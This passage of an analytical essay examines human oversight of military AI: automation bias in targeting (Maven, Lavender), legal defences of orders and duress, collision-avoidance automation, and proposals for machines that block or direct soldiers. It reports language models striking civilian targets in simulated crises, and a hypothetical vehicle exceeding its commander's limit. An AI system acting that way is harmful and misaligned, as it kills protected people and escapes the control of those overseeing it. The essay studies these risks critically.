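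The officials eventually overrode the report. They had the original intelligence, and intercepting a ship takes long enough for somebody to read it. It isn't clear whether they checked the intelligence because a procedure required them to or because somebody happened to be suspicious. CNN found no single standard across the military for verifying AI-generated information, so luck may have played a part.

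The story relies on four anonymous sources. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Central Command did not immediately comment.

### How good advice discourages checking

Reviewers who receive many recommendations have less time for each one, and they can also come to believe that checking is pointless. Suppose that 1 percent of a day's 1,000 recommended targets are wrong and that twenty reviewers check fifty each. The chance that all fifty of a reviewer's targets are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Most of the reviewers could therefore check every target carefully and find nothing to reject, even though the day's list contained about ten wrong targets.

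Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If Bloomberg's sources are right that some staff trusted Maven too much, a good record may partly explain why.

People can also defer to a machine when they have few recommendations to review. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system called Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on the team's resources. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

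Wilcox and Metcalf believe that the plan anchored the team's thinking and nearly made it lose the game. They acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, and a single remark can't show how common such deference is. The team eventually found the flaw, which a reviewer with 86 seconds might not have done, but not every player was willing to use the time and information they had.

### What commanders ask for

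Lavender, the Israeli system for identifying suspected members of Hamas, is probably the best-known example of a right to override that was only a formality. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers early in the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions, despite evidence that as many as 10 percent of the people it marked were marked wrongly.

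Kahn and colleagues, citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, write that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted, which were part of Israel's rules of engagement.

This moves much of the responsibility from the soldier at the screen to the officers who set the rules. But it doesn't show that the soldier could refuse. If commanders had decided to accept a certain rate of error, a soldier who insisted on more evidence for every name would have been resisting their policy as well as the software's advice. The two accounts disagree about how long soldiers had to decide, but they could both be right that soldiers approved names without much scrutiny. A soldier who knew that his commander expected him to rubber-stamp names could do so after ten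 minutes as easily as after ten seconds.

The Pentagon has also made clear that it prefers speed. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI strategy in January 2026, he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers," according to a CNN story excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* quotes his line "no stupid rules of engagement."

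NPR reports that Hegseth also made a 90 percent cut to the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm. These teams helped commanders verify that targets were military and list the schools and religious sites that forces must not strike. An American official told NPR that Central Command had only one person left on this work. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the Minab site before the strike, and linked their absence partly to the cuts.

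After the staff cuts, a reviewer who doubted a target would have had fewer colleagues to ask, and fewer whose job was to object. This could plausibly have made refusal harder, but nobody seems to have published evidence that a superior discouraged anyone from rejecting the Minab target. The specialists might also have missed the school if they had received only the outdated record.

Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If an army judges its progress by the number of targets it hits, every rejected target makes the results look worse. An officer who correctly removes a school from the target list lowers the day's total, and the total doesn't show why.

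### Whose mistakes come to light?

Suppose headquarters asks for an explanation whenever an officer rejects a recommendation, but never reviews the ones he approves. An officer who correctly rejects five targets has to write five explanations, while one who wrongly approves five has nothing to explain. In the earlier model of an officer's decision, the army has added a penalty to every refusal, even if it never meant to punish anybody.

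There is less evidence for this problem than for the others. Public accounts of Maven don't describe how it records refusals or what happens to the people who make them. They do give reasons to doubt that the military reliably discovers which approvals were wrong. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," not whether a human or a machine decides. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after serious civilian harm.

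The Minab strike came to light, but it killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at a named school. A strike that wrongly killed two farmers on a remote road might attract no investigation. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The increase alone doesn't show that the software caused the harm, since the number or type of strikes may also have changed.

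Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. This is another reason to expect reviewers to be cautious about approving strikes, if approval feels like an action. But when a list of targets is moving through the system and everyone expects approval, letting the next one through may feel more like inaction.

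### Did the crew of the *Vincennes* override a correct machine?

Military officers can also make terrible mistakes by disregarding what their machines show them. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. By their account, the crew rejected a correct identification from the ship's Aegis combat system.

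The Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that description. Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting an identification code in the mode that civil airliners use, though military aircraft use it too. The system gave the crew readings such as altitude and speed but did not label the plane a civilian airliner, so the crew had to work out what it was.

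Some of the crew told the captain that the plane was descending toward the ship, when the readings showed it climbing, and that it had transmitted a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the inquiry, an operator had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, because he had not moved his equipment's listening area along with the plane. The inquiry concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part in the other errors. The captain had only a few minutes to decide, during a gun battle with Iranian boats.

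The *Vincennes* crew misread or misreported correct data from Aegis, and the captain relied on what they told him. They did not override a correct recommendation, because Aegis had not made one. The incident is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, though it does show people failing to use accurate information from a machine.

It also shows that having a way to check isn't enough. The correct altitude was available on the ship's consoles, but not on the large displays in front of the captain. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry's main findings and recommended further work on the design of the screens. Reviewers need evidence they can find and understand in the time they have, and preferably a colleague who will examine it independently.

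### Deciding before anyone sits at the screen

Some researchers think this attention to the last person in the process is misplaced. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. People also exercise control when they test a system, write the doctrine for its use and train its operators. Bode and her colleagues make a related argument for building human agency into every stage.

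Kahn's best example is the launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer can set the correct angle more reliably than they can. Under the flight manual, the pilot must "remain out of the loop" but watch closely. The Navy still controls its aircraft under this rule, because it decided, on good evidence, that an override at that moment would cause crashes.

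A targeting decision differs from a catapult launch in ways that weaken the comparison. Every launch poses nearly the same problem, and everyone can see at once whether it succeeded, so engineers can find out how well the computer works. Good results on other buildings can't establish whether a particular building in Minab is still part of a base. The army may not learn of a mistake until long after the strike, if ever.

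Decisions made before a war can still greatly improve targeting. An army could forbid strikes on any site that nobody had photographed in the past month, require the software to show the date of its evidence beside each recommendation, or limit how many targets a reviewer receives in an hour. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners see the software fail in training before they rely on it in operations.

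Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments humans should keep making. He points to British targeting doctrine, where a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Even a lawful strike may alienate people whose help an army needs. Rules written in advance can ensure that somebody considers whether a strike should go ahead, but they can't settle the matter for every target.

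One objection is that none of this helps a reviewer whose superiors have already made the wrong choices. If engineers left out the date of the evidence and commanders set a quota, he can't reverse those decisions. It would also be misleading to add the agency an engineer exercised two years ago to the reviewer's and conclude that "humans" had plenty of control, particularly if the reviewer gets the blame.

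I think the objection is right about the individual, but the earlier stages still matter because the choices made there determine whether he will have time and evidence later.

 

### Signs of a working override

The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is the easiest thing to measure, but it means little alone. If they reject none of 1,000 recommended targets, the machine may have been right every time, or they may be approving everything without checking. To find out, a separate team could investigate a random sample of the recommendations using new photographs and other sources. If it found that 2 percent were wrong, about 20 of the 1,000 targets would be wrong. Reviewers who had caught 15 of those would clearly be using their power to refuse. A 2 percent rejection rate would not be enough to show this, because reviewers could reach it by rejecting 20 correct targets and missing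 every wrong one.

The sample would have to be fairly large. With an error rate of 2 percent, a sample of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing no errors, while a sample of 150 has a 5 percent chance. An army could also plant recommendations it knows are wrong, as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. It would have to do this in exercises, or make sure that no planted target could ever be passed to a weapon.

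How an army treats people who refuse recommendations is another sign of whether the right to override is real. Investigators could compare the careers of officers who reject many recommendations with those of officers who reject few, and check whether rejecting a target takes a written justification when approving it takes one click. They could also check whether the army later reviews approvals as often as refusals. Even a correct refusal may bring trouble. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, later said that his superiors had reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm.

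The right to override depends most on whether the reviewer can check the recommendation, because a refusal without evidence is only a guess. An army could test this by giving reviewers old files like the one for Minab, in which the record describes a base and a recent photograph shows a school. It could count how many reviewers find the photograph and how long they take. If hardly anyone finds it in the time real reviews allow, protecting officers who refuse will not save the school, because reviewers will see no reason to refuse.

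## Where does the law draw the line?

A soldier who kills civilians on a machine's advice, or because it threatened him, may be tried for it. He may have been more or less free to refuse, but a criminal court must either convict or acquit him. The court applies fixed conditions to decide whether he is guilty. If he is, it can shorten his sentence to reflect the pressure he faced.

The best-known conditions come from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). The treaty's *General Principles of Criminal Law* covers both orders and threats. The United States hasn't joined the court, so an American soldier would normally face a court-martial under somewhat different rules.

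### Superior orders

William Calley told his court-martial that Captain Medina had ordered him to kill the villagers at My Lai, which Medina denied. The judge instructed the jury that an order would be no defense if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was unlawful. The jury convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute has a similar test. Someone who commits a crime on orders is guilty unless three conditions all hold:

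- He had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior who gave the order.
- He didn't know that the order was unlawful.
- The order wasn't manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, which leaves the defense available mainly for war crimes.

Articles of War's *Superior Orders*, a commentary by the German government lawyer Fin-Jasper Langmack, describes the treaty article as a diplomatic compromise. Some states thought that an order should never excuse an international crime. Others, chiefly the United States, argued that armies need prompt obedience and that soldiers often can't judge an order's legality in the confusion of battle. The Israeli court that tried Adolf Eichmann wrote that manifest unlawfulness should "fly like a black flag above the order given." Langmack points out that some crimes against humanity,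 such as certain unlawful detentions, are much harder to recognize than that, yet the treaty treats orders to commit them as manifestly unlawful.

### Can a machine give an order?

Article 33 applies to orders from "a Government or of a superior, whether military or civilian." Software has no rank, and the ICC can try only people, so a recommendation from a system like Maven is very unlikely to count as an order by itself.

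AI advice can still influence a soldier in some of the ways an order does. *Guidance orders, coercive orders* (Vallini, 2026) distinguishes how orders guide people from how they coerce them. In a war where killing has become normal, an order guides a soldier by telling him when and whom to kill, so he doesn't have to work it out himself. It coerces him through a threat, or through a drilled habit of instant obedience. A list of recommended targets can provide the guidance without a superior's authority. But Vallini interprets Article 33 as requiring a coercive order and strict subordination as well, so persuasive advice wouldn't be enough.

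An officer can make the software's recommendations binding by ordering troops to strike whatever it recommends. An army could do the same with a regulation that punishes soldiers for disregarding them. In 2024 the ICC ruled on superior orders for the first time, in the case of Al Hassan, who served in the police of an armed group that controlled Timbuktu. The judges implicitly accepted that such a group's orders could create a legal obligation to obey. Langmack agrees, because the group's members belonged to a hierarchy that punished disobedience. On that reasoning, a soldier whose army punishes him for ignoring software could also have an obligation to obey. The order would still come from the officer or the government, who would be responsible for giving it.

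A standing order to follow the software may look lawful, since the software is supposed to find military targets. The order shouldn't protect a soldier who sees children in a schoolyard at the recommended target and strikes anyway. But many recommendations are little more than coordinates and a label, which may give him no sign that the strike would be a crime.

Soldiers can't assume that the software has applied the law. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models chose military actions. All three attacked civilian targets, with Llama 3.1 averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaging 0.90. These rates don't predict how often Maven would recommend an unlawful strike, because the models acted as nations rather than advising officers, and newer models have since replaced them.

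The Al Hassan judges also limited the defense of superior orders to people who commit a crime themselves, excluding those who assist or contribute. An analyst who passed on an unlawful target list under orders might have no defense, while the pilot who bombed the target might have one. Langmack objects that people who assist from a distance can find it even harder to tell that an order is unlawful.

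### Following bad advice

ICC crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact that negates them. If a soldier fires on villagers because software labeled them gunmen, and he honestly believes the label, he doesn't intend to attack civilians. He usually doesn't need the superior-orders defense in Article 33.

Article 32 doesn't expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. A reviewer who approved a target without looking at it might therefore avoid conviction at the ICC, though his own army could punish him for negligence. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) was stricter and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, a reviewer who noticed signs of a school and didn't care could be guilty.

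The soldier's innocence can also make it harder to convict his commander. Under Article 28, commanders answer for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. If the software misled the soldiers, they may have committed no crime for the commander to answer for. A commander who knew that the labels were false and used them to get villagers killed could still be convicted under Article 25, which covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even someone innocent.

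### Duress

A lieutenant who obeys "Cease fire or I shoot" commits no war crime by stopping, so he would rarely need a defense. The defense of duress matters if a drone threatens to kill him unless he fires on the villagers. The drone might do this because it is faulty, an enemy has hijacked it, or his own commanders want a massacre.

Article 31(1)(d) requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the soldier or someone else. The threat must cause his conduct, and he must act "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid it. He must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid.

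These conditions exclude most of the pressure that machines could put on soldiers. The warning "Your refusal will be reported" isn't a threat of death or injury, even if the report would send an officer to prison for years. Using a commanding voice or a pleading child's voice doesn't meet the conditions either.

It is less clear how soon the harm must come. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda abducted Dominic Ongwen as a child, and he became one of its commanders. He argued that he had lived in constant fear. The Conversation's *Dominic Ongwen* reports that the ICC's judges required the threatened harm to come "reasonably soon," and that witnesses described a confident commander who had disobeyed orders several times. International Justice Monitor's *ICC Convicts Ongwen of 61 War Crimes and Crimes Against Humanity* reports that the trial judges found no basis for saying that he faced imminent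 death.

In the Al Hassan case, Judge Mindua interpreted duress differently. Armed Groups and International Law's *The Defences of Duress and Mistake of Law* (2025) explains that his findings, combined with another judge's dissent on other grounds, led to acquittals on charges that included rape and sexual slavery. Lubaale's *The Defence Of Duress* (2025) considers the court's rulings inconsistent. A drone aiming at the lieutenant should meet even the test in Ongwen's case, but a rumor that the army uses drones to hunt deserters probably wouldn't.

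Under Article 31, the threat may come from "other persons" or from "other circumstances beyond that person's control." If an officer programmed the drone to threaten soldiers, he made the threat through it. If the drone malfunctioned, its behavior would be a circumstance beyond the lieutenant's control. The lieutenant could plead duress in either case, though philosophers may doubt that anyone coerces him in the second. No court seems to have tested this reading in a case involving a machine.

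Some national laws are narrower. The Nigerian criminal code, quoted in *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah* (1997), requires a threat by "some person actually present" who can carry it out. A threat from a drone whose operator is hundreds of miles away might not qualify. Canada had a similar requirement until its Supreme Court struck it down in 2001.

The lieutenant would also have to show that he had no reasonable way out, such as taking cover, calling the operator, firing wide or shooting down the drone. Even then, he would have saved himself by killing a house full of people, which is hard to see as the smaller harm. Judges at the ICTY disagreed about this problem in Dražen Erdemović's case.

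### Kill or be killed

On 16 July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, Bosnian Serb soldiers shot about 1,200 unarmed Muslim men at a farm near Pilica. Erdemović, aged 23, was in the firing squad and thought he had killed about seventy of them. According to his account in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1997), he refused at first, and the others told him, "line up with them and we will kill you too." He also tried to spare one man, but the officer in charge wanted no witnesses.

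Erdemovic pleaded guilty, and the trial judges sentenced him to ten years. On appeal, the judges ruled three to two that duress is not a complete defense for a soldier who kills innocent people, according to ICTY's *The Appeals Chamber rules that Drazen Erdemovic should enter a new plea* (1997). They also sent the case back because he hadn't understood the charges when he pleaded. In 1998 new judges accepted that he had faced a real risk of death and sentenced him to five years, according to ICTY's *Drazen Erdemovic sentenced to 5 Years of imprisonment* (1998).

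McDonald and Vohrah, two of the three judges in the majority, found no settled international rule on whether duress can excuse killing. Countries in the civil law tradition generally allow duress as a defense to any crime, at least in theory, while most common law countries exclude murder. The two judges therefore chose the rule they thought would best protect civilians in war, which was that duress does not excuse a soldier who kills them. They argued that otherwise a commander could give his men immunity by threatening them. They also expected soldiers to resist threats better than civilians do, because the job carries a risk of death. Judges could still allow for the pressure on a soldier by reducing his sentence, even to nothing.

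They didn't think a threat destroys a person's will. They quoted Lord Kilbrandon, a Scottish judge, who described giving in to a threat as "a calculated decision to do what he knows to be wrong." This is close to Aristotle's view of the captain who throws his cargo overboard.

Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, replied that if there is no special rule for killing, the general rule on duress applies. That rule has four conditions: an immediate threat to life or limb, no adequate way to escape it, a crime that isn't disproportionate to the threat, and a situation the accused didn't bring on himself. Cassese accepted that a man who kills to save himself will almost never meet the third condition. But he thought Erdemović might, because the other soldiers would have shot the victims anyway, and by refusing he would "forfeit his life for no benefit to anyone."

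Cassese gave the example of a driver who unknowingly brings prisoners to their execution. The executioners then order him to shoot one of the prisoners or be killed himself. Cassese didn't think the law should require martyrdom. He also didn't think a token sentence would solve the problem, because a conviction still means that the driver should have acted differently.

McDonald and Vohrah called this exception a "half-way house." Most people would be just as unwilling to die if their deaths would save the victims, so an excuse based on what we can expect of people should cover those cases too. That is a good answer to Cassese's point about martyrdom, but not to his other argument, that a refusal which saves nobody only adds another death.

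His exception is hard to apply in practice, because every member of a firing squad can say that the others would have done the killing. Later the same day, Erdemović refused to help shoot about 500 more men, and got away with it because three comrades supported him. Other soldiers killed those men anyway, by his account, but his refusal shows that a threat may weaken when several people refuse together. A threat from a drone with a fixed firing rule might not weaken in this way.

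Whether Cassese's exception would cover a lieutenant under a drone depends partly on the drone's weapons. If it could destroy the house, and would if he refused, the villagers would die whatever he did. If it carried only a gun that couldn't reach them indoors, his refusal might save them, and he would have a much weaker case.

The Rome Statute, which governments adopted four months after Erdemović's second sentence, doesn't exclude killing from the defense of duress. This is closer to Cassese's position, though the condition about greater harm is still hard to meet. The American Manual for Courts-Martial still excludes the killing of an innocent person from the defense. The same lieutenant might have a defense at the ICC but not at an American court-martial.

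These rules treat a soldier who trusted a false label very differently from one who gave in to an armed drone's threats. The first could have refused without penalty, but he is probably innocent because he didn't know whom he was killing. The second knew, and has to rely on an excuse that some courts won't accept. This difference is defensible, since blame depends on knowledge as well as freedom, but it means that a verdict isn't a reliable measure of how much agency a soldier had.

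### Can a commander ignore an accurate machine?

This report has so far discussed the danger that people will follow machines too readily, but a commander may also get into legal trouble by disregarding one. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Articles of War's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that much of the difficulty lies in words such as "feasible," which were hard to apply long before AI.

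Courts judge commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly expected a Soviet advance, which never came. The ICTY later asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

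Suppose a drone with a good record reports civilians in a house, and the commander attacks without looking at its image. A prosecutor could argue that he failed to take a feasible precaution, because checking the image would have taken seconds. As such systems improve and armies use them more widely, it will be harder to call a commander reasonable if he ignores them.

But a commander can have a duty to consider a warning without having a duty to obey it. Suppose the drone reports civilians in 95 percent of the houses that contain them and in 5 percent of those that don't. If one house in ten contains civilians, only about 68 percent of its warnings will be correct. A commander whose scouts have just searched the house may have good grounds to disagree. The drone may also be less accurate in smoke or in an unfamiliar city than it was in tests, and he may be unable to find out why it gave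 the warning.

The law also gives a commander much stronger reason to heed a warning about civilians than a recommendation to strike. Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a credible warning can oblige him to check or hold fire. The laws of war don't generally oblige him to attack a lawful target, though his own army may order him to.

In practice, a commander may not feel the difference between considering a warning and obeying it. If he overrules the drone and civilians die, investigators will find the warning in its log. If he obeys a false warning and loses two of his own men, they may be more forgiving. Investigators could reduce this pressure to obey by asking what he did to check the warning and what evidence he had against it, instead of treating the override as proof of fault.

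### Official rules on human judgment

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Kahn and colleagues still cited it as American policy in May 2026. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike. It applies to weapon systems, so it would cover a drone that shoots at soldiers but generally not software that only recommends targets.

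The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI is broader. It urges governments to train people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias." Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but it isn't legally binding. A May 2025 draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias."

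The talks haven't produced binding rules, which the United States and Russia have both resisted. The talks are also about weapons, so any rules that emerge may not cover software that only gives advice.

If the wording on automation bias stays in a final text, armies will have to decide how it applies to a reviewer with a long list of targets. Training alone wouldn't give the reviewer the time or evidence to check them.

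## Should a machine ever be able to stop or compel a soldier?

Machines already have this kind of power over some pilots. Airline crews must obey a device that tells them to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and a computer in some fighter jets can take the controls. Both devices save lives, but they work under conditions that a drone monitoring a firefight would rarely encounter.

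### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems exchange signals and choose opposite maneuvers, such as a climb for one and a descent for the other. Each system then gives its crew an instruction, called a "resolution advisory." In 2002 the rules didn't make clear what pilots should do if an air traffic controller told them to do the opposite of the advisory.

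That night a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo jet with a crew of two were converging at the same height over southern Germany. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident bureau, a controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as its pilot pushed the nose down, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot with no duties on the flight said the system was telling them to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was "guiding us down."

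The controller, who was working alone at two workstations, did not know about the advisories and repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and they collided about 35 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people aboard.

The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited maneuvers against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. In October 2002 it recommended that pilots be required to obey the advisories whatever a controller told them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, changed its rules accordingly in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

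Britain's version of the rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It also bars the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The pilot in command is still responsible for avoiding a collision, under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*.

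The best reason for this rule is that the two maneuvers have to match. If each crew chose its own direction, two sensible choices could cancel each other out. Pilots also have poor evidence of their own. ICAO warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that caused the advisory, particularly at night. A needless climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm. A lieutenant who gets an instruction from a drone to hold fire is in a different position. Nobody else's safety depends on his matching another machine's move, he may see things that the drone can't, and a needless pause may get his men killed.

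Pilots don't always follow an advisory, even when a binding rule requires it. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, studied 1,184 advisories. Eight seconds after the advisory, pilots were responding correctly in only 38 percent of cases and doing the opposite in 33 percent. The study can't show how many pilots refused and how many were confused or slow. Airbus offers a function that helps crews by having the autopilot fly the maneuver.

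### A jet that pulls itself up

The automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, can take control of the jet without waiting for the pilot to act. It continually predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to pass the last point at which it could still pull up, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up hard, and then returns control. In 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his jet out of the dive that followed.

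The computer acts so late because pilots often fly low on purpose. By that point, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. If the computer is wrong, the pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

This machine takes very little agency from pilots, because an unconscious pilot has none to lose and a conscious one can overrule the computer. The system can work with a cancel switch because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground. A rifle that could block a shot but had a similar switch might stop a soldier who had mistaken a farmer for a gunman, but a soldier who meant to kill the farmer would cancel the block.

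### Minotaurs and centaurs

Both of these systems take charge for a few seconds. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to direct soldiers for much longer. They were responding to Paul Scharre, a defense analyst who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. Scharre had described future teams of people and machines as centaurs, with a human head in charge of a powerful animal body. Sparrow and Henschke think many teams will instead be minotaurs, with a machine as the head and people as the body.

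They base this prediction on what machines did well in 2023. Software could already rank targets and plan routes, while robots struggled to cross mud or load a gun. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms select what to ship, and workers fetch the items shown on their handheld devices. An artillery crew that carries and loads shells for targets that software has chosen would be in much the same position.

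A machine could end up in command without an army ever formally deciding to put it there. Suppose a headset marks threats for an infantry squad. If it is usually right, and draws on sensor data the soldiers can't see, anyone who overrules it puts the others at risk. Sparrow and Henschke expect such advice eventually to have "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders." They suspect something similar has already happened with a gun that shoots down incoming rockets. A person has to authorize its shots, but the computer is effectively in charge if that person is unlikely ever to contradict it.

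They see a strong moral case for minotaurs, which could prevent friendly fire, expose soldiers to less danger and win just wars. But they have several worries. Machines may not care about the people they send into danger. Kant thought we must never treat people merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers that respect. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, people are unfree if they live under arbitrary power, and a machine's power may always be arbitrary because machines can't give and answer reasons. Parents whose child died on a machine's orders may also find nobody to blame.

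Sparrow and Henschke think human command is open to much the same objections. Officers also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, and soldiers accept this when they enlist. They still feel that giving a machine that authority is wrong, because it seems to express the idea that machines are better than people. They add that if a machine may not tell people what to do, it is hard to see how a machine could be allowed to kill them.

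Scharre replied to Sparrow in *AI* (2023), a U.S. Army War College podcast discussion. He conceded that in chess, where teams of people and computers once beat either alone, the human now "just gets in the way." His case for human-led teams therefore rests on more than performance. He thinks there may be tasks that machines could do well but shouldn't do, and he regards decisions about the use of force as the essence of the military profession. He also pointed out that societies choose how to use a technology, and that China and the United States have made different choices about facial recognition.

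This answers the claim that minotaurs are inevitable, but it doesn't address the competitive pressure behind that claim. Scharre acknowledged that a country that falls behind in war could cease to exist. In the discussion, Sparrow's position was closer to Scharre's than the article might suggest. He doubted that many people would enlist to be "fodder for the machines," and he firmly opposed starting a war because a machine recommended it.

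There is a little evidence that recruits would object. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Paul Lushenko and Sparrow, which found that American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the humans. The cadets may not act as they say they would, particularly if the machine-led teams had fewer casualties.

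Sparrow also worried that generals who left command to machines would lose the skill to take it back. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe a "minotaur drift" in which tired staffs let software direct their thinking because editing a plan is easier than creating one. They would not let software direct strategy, and would let it direct work at lower levels only if commanders deliberately approved it, which would at least keep an army from handing over command by accident.

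### Weapons that refuse

Other proposals would give machines a veto without putting them in command. In the 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, software that sits between a robot's planning system and its weapon. It checks each proposed shot against rules drawn from the laws of war and the robot's orders, and blocks any shot that would break them. It can also look for a less harmful way to attack, such as using a smaller weapon.

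Arkin's governor mainly restrains a robot, so it need not take a decision away from any soldier. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, who worked on military autonomy in Australia, proposed something narrower that could also restrain people. Their "minimally just" AI would recognize a few targets that forces must not attack, such as a building marked with a red cross or people surrendering, and would make the weapon abort. It wouldn't judge whether an attack was lawful overall. A missile with this software might turn away from a hospital even if a person had chosen it as the target.

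Hepworth and colleagues would give machines more discretion. "Meaningful human control" usually requires that a person be able to supervise a system and intervene. They argue that this requirement slows autonomous systems and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. A commander would tell the machine a mission's purpose and limits, as many armies do with junior officers, and let the machine work out how to carry it out.

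In their imagined example, a driverless vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves this once contact returns.

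Hepworth and colleagues chose a case in which exceeding the limit helps everyone, so most people would want the vehicle to keep going. The commander's approval came after the machine had acted, so it couldn't have prevented a mistake. The same discretion would be much more dangerous in a drone that enforced a ceasefire. If that drone lost its link to headquarters, falling back on giving advice would be safer than taking on more authority.

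### Ten thousand engagements

A machine could block a soldier's shot, threaten him until he stops, or order him to attack. Blocking is the easiest to defend, because it prevents a killing without forcing the soldier to do anything or making him fear the machine. The main difficulty with blocking is that unlawful attacks may be rare compared with lawful ones.

Suppose that soldiers in a war take part in 10,000 engagements, of which 10 are unlawful, and that a lock on their weapons stops 95 percent of the unlawful ones and 2 percent of the lawful ones. On average, the lock would stop 9.5 unlawful engagements and about 200 lawful ones, so fewer than 5 percent of its interventions would be correct.

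The lock might still be worth having. If each unlawful engagement would have killed ten civilians, the lock would save 95 lives. If everyone's life counts equally, it would do more harm than good only if every two wrongful stops led to more than about one death. That is plausible for a squad under fire at close range, but much less so for a missile crew watching a parked truck.

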